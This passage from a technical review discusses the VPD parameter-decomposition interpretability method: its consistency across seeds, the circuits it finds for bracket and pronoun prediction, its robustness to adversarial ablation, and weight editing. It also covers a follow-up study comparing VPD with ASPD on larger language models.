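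Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and paired each part with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole rank-one parts, and about 0.5 for their reading and writing directions separately. The output directions of ordinary transcoders had a similarity of 0.81, and those of cross-layer transcoders 0.61. If two runs on the same model give such different parts, it is hard to regard either set as the model's true mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that degeneracy may allow many equally faithful decompositions, which is the kind of freedom LIB was supposed to remove.

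### How does the model close a bracket?

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the parts work together on the text `< u , v >`. After "v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547, so it must be using information from the opening bracket three tokens earlier.

The researchers started with all the parts needed for this text and searched for the smallest set that still predicts the bracket. They then drew arrows between the parts in this set. An arrow's strength is the derivative of the later part's activation with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier part's activation and importance. They blocked the derivative from passing through other parts, so each arrow shows only a direct effect.

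When they simply switched off everything outside the set, 14 parts were enough. On the main path, parts of the first layer's MLP process the opening bracket. Attention in the third layer carries this information to "v", where parts of the third and fourth MLPs turn it into a prediction of the closing bracket. Two parts that write the output of these MLPs are especially important. Removing one from the original model lowered the closing bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then still favoured closing symbols, but of the wrong kind, such as a round bracket.

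This explanation is incomplete, because the 14 parts failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove. A set needed 158 parts to withstand such removals. For the same bracket directly after "u", to which the model gives a lower probability, the set had 162.

The second layer's attention shows why switching off everything outside the 158-part set is misleading. Removing its output parts at "v" from the original model reduced the bracket's probability to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. When the researchers removed the same parts from the set and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed close to 1. With adversarial removals, it fell to 0.021, so the parts seem unnecessary only when nothing else in the model is raising the probability of other answers.

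The same thing happened with "The princess lost her crown". Six parts were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, above the original model's 0.586, but under adversarial removals the probability fell below 0.0005. The larger set, with 150 parts, gave only 0.443 under adversarial removals, so it still missed some of the computation. For a similar sentence about a prince, the corresponding set had 160 parts, including 95 of the princess sentence's 150 at the same positions. This reuse is encouraging because it suggests that the method doesn't produce a new mechanism for every sentence.

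These results also cast doubt on small circuits found by other methods, because many studies test a circuit by switching off everything else at once. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to be widespread, but their evidence comes from a few short texts.

But 158 parts are a lot to understand for one bracket, and the researchers describe the roles of only some of them. They also stress that the graph shows influences rather than the computation itself. It can show that one part strongly affects another on this text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from it, because it doesn't include the function that connects them. Its arrows also rely on gradients, so saturated softmaxes are as much of a problem as they were for LIB.

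### What happens under a stronger attack?

The decomposition's resistance to adversarial removals has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and the altered model, which is zero if the two give every token the same probability. They let the adversary improve its removals for different numbers of steps:

| Steps of optimisation | Divergence |
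|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. The adversary removed only parts that VPD had labelled unneeded, but after 160 steps the altered model is far worse than this uniform model, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

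The researchers respond that complete resistance would be undesirable, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise. They suggest asking which removals people would actually make when studying or editing a model. That is reasonable for editing, but the adversary in this test had to use the same removals on all 128 texts in the batch, a restriction meant to stop it from exploiting the noise in a single text. A collapse under that restriction suggests that some labels are systematically wrong. The researchers also suspect that much more resistance is achievable, and say they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations safely.

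An editing experiment gives some idea of how useful the parts are in practice. The team found a part that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing direction so that the model would predict the letter "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked without any training examples. A conventional fine-tuning method did better with 947 examples. With only ten, fine-tuning had smaller side effects than the edit on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this example because the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

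### Are the connections sparse?

VPD's training has no penalty on connections, so it doesn't directly favour a sparse graph. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues took a first look at how subcomponents interact inside an MLP. Two subcomponents that feed the same neuron can change each other's effect, because the neuron responds nonlinearly to their sum. The team estimated the strength of these interactions by multiplying a measure of how much the subcomponents' weights overlap on the same neurons by a measure of how often both are needed and strongly active at the same position.

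For example, suppose one part feeds two neurons equally, and a second part feeds one of those neurons and a third neuron equally. The overlap in weights is ½. If the second part is active at one in ten of the positions where the first is active, and equally strongly, the estimated interaction is ½ × 1/10 = 0.05, on a scale where a part's interaction with itself is 1.

In the first layer, most estimates were far below 1. Many of the large ones were for pairs of parts that the team had grouped together because they tend to be needed at the same time. Others involved a few parts that interact with almost everything, like the two positional directions that dominated LIB's graph for GPT2-small. The second layer had many more interactions, which the team thinks may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly. The measure is crude because it doesn't test whether an interaction affects the output.

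VPD's groups of parts are also its closest equivalent to LIB's modules. One group contains attention parts from the second and third layers that respond to opening angle brackets. This is some progress, since LIB found no modules in language models, but VPD groups parts that are needed together, while LIB's modules were meant to be sets of features that are connected to each other. The team did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it.

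It is tempting to set VPD's 2.1% beside the 5% to 20% of edges that LIB needed in GPT2-small, but the figures measure different things:

| | LIB | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Connections between features in adjacent layers | Parts of weight matrices |
| What the count covers | All inputs together | One text position at a time |
| Rise in loss | Up to 0.1 for each step | 0.23 for all 24 matrices together |
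| Model | GPT2-small, 12 layers | A model with four layers |

VPD's figure would be very different if it covered all inputs, because each of the 9,972 parts in use is needed on some input. LIB's figure might also be better if it were measured one position at a time, since an edge that matters on one text may not matter on another. Bushnaq and colleagues did not run LIB on their model, so they can't say how much of the difference between the two figures comes from the methods.

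VPD comes closest to a sparse description for all inputs in the second layer's attention, where it uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. Whatever the text, at most 15 × 48 = 720 query-key pairs can interact to determine where the model attends. That is few enough to inspect, but the team suspects that VPD decomposed this layer badly.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of count for both methods. The researchers define an average of their arrows over a whole dataset, which resembles LIB's interaction graph. One could remove the weakest of these averaged arrows until the loss rose by 0.1, then compare the resulting count with LIB's, ideally on the same model.

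### Does it work on larger models?

A follow-up paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), suggests that VPD may not have found this structure. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai ran VPD on one weight matrix from each of three models: GPT2-small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In intruder detection, where guessing gives 0.20, VPD scored 0.37 on GPT2-small but only 0.20 and 0.22 on the larger models. Ignoring small importances did not fix those two low scores.

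The researchers also tried to weaken chosen features in a matrix's output by removing the parts that most affected those features. With VPD, removing these parts was no more precise than removing the same number at random.

Cao and colleagues think VPD performs poorly because its training signal comes from the model's final output, which may be many layers away from the matrix. They added a second objective that trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output. This raised the scores on the larger models only to 0.25 and 0.24, so distance from the final output can't be the whole explanation.

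Poor settings may be another reason. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the weight on the importance penalty is one of the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues list the same value for all three models, though they report that adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not change their conclusions. The negative result would be more convincing if VPD still failed on these models after its developers had tuned it themselves.

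Cao and colleagues propose an alternative, ASPD, which combines parameter decomposition with something like a sparse autoencoder. It learns sparse features of the residual stream and gives each feature its own rank-one piece of the weight matrix, used only when that feature is active. The active pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 on the three models, and its edits were two to seven times as precise as random edits when the target was a single feature.

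But ASPD achieves this by dropping much of what distinguished parameter decomposition. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't test whether the inactive ones can be left in, so ASPD has less protection against feature splitting and against finding mechanisms that the model doesn't have. It is close to a transcoder, and a transcoder that the same researchers adapted for single matrices did about as well on Qwen-3-8B, with a score of 0.60. The results may therefore be stronger evidence for sparse features than for splitting up weights.

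ASPD provides some evidence about GPT2-small, the model on which LIB did worst. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 pieces and looked for a circuit that earlier researchers had found. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the circuit detects that "John" appears twice and helps the model predict "Mary". Cao and colleagues found pieces that match several of the circuit's steps, including one that responds to repeated names. Removing a pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention to the repeated name. However, they knew from the earlier work which attention heads to inspect, whereas LIB's team had no such guide when it tried to interpret the graph for block 6.
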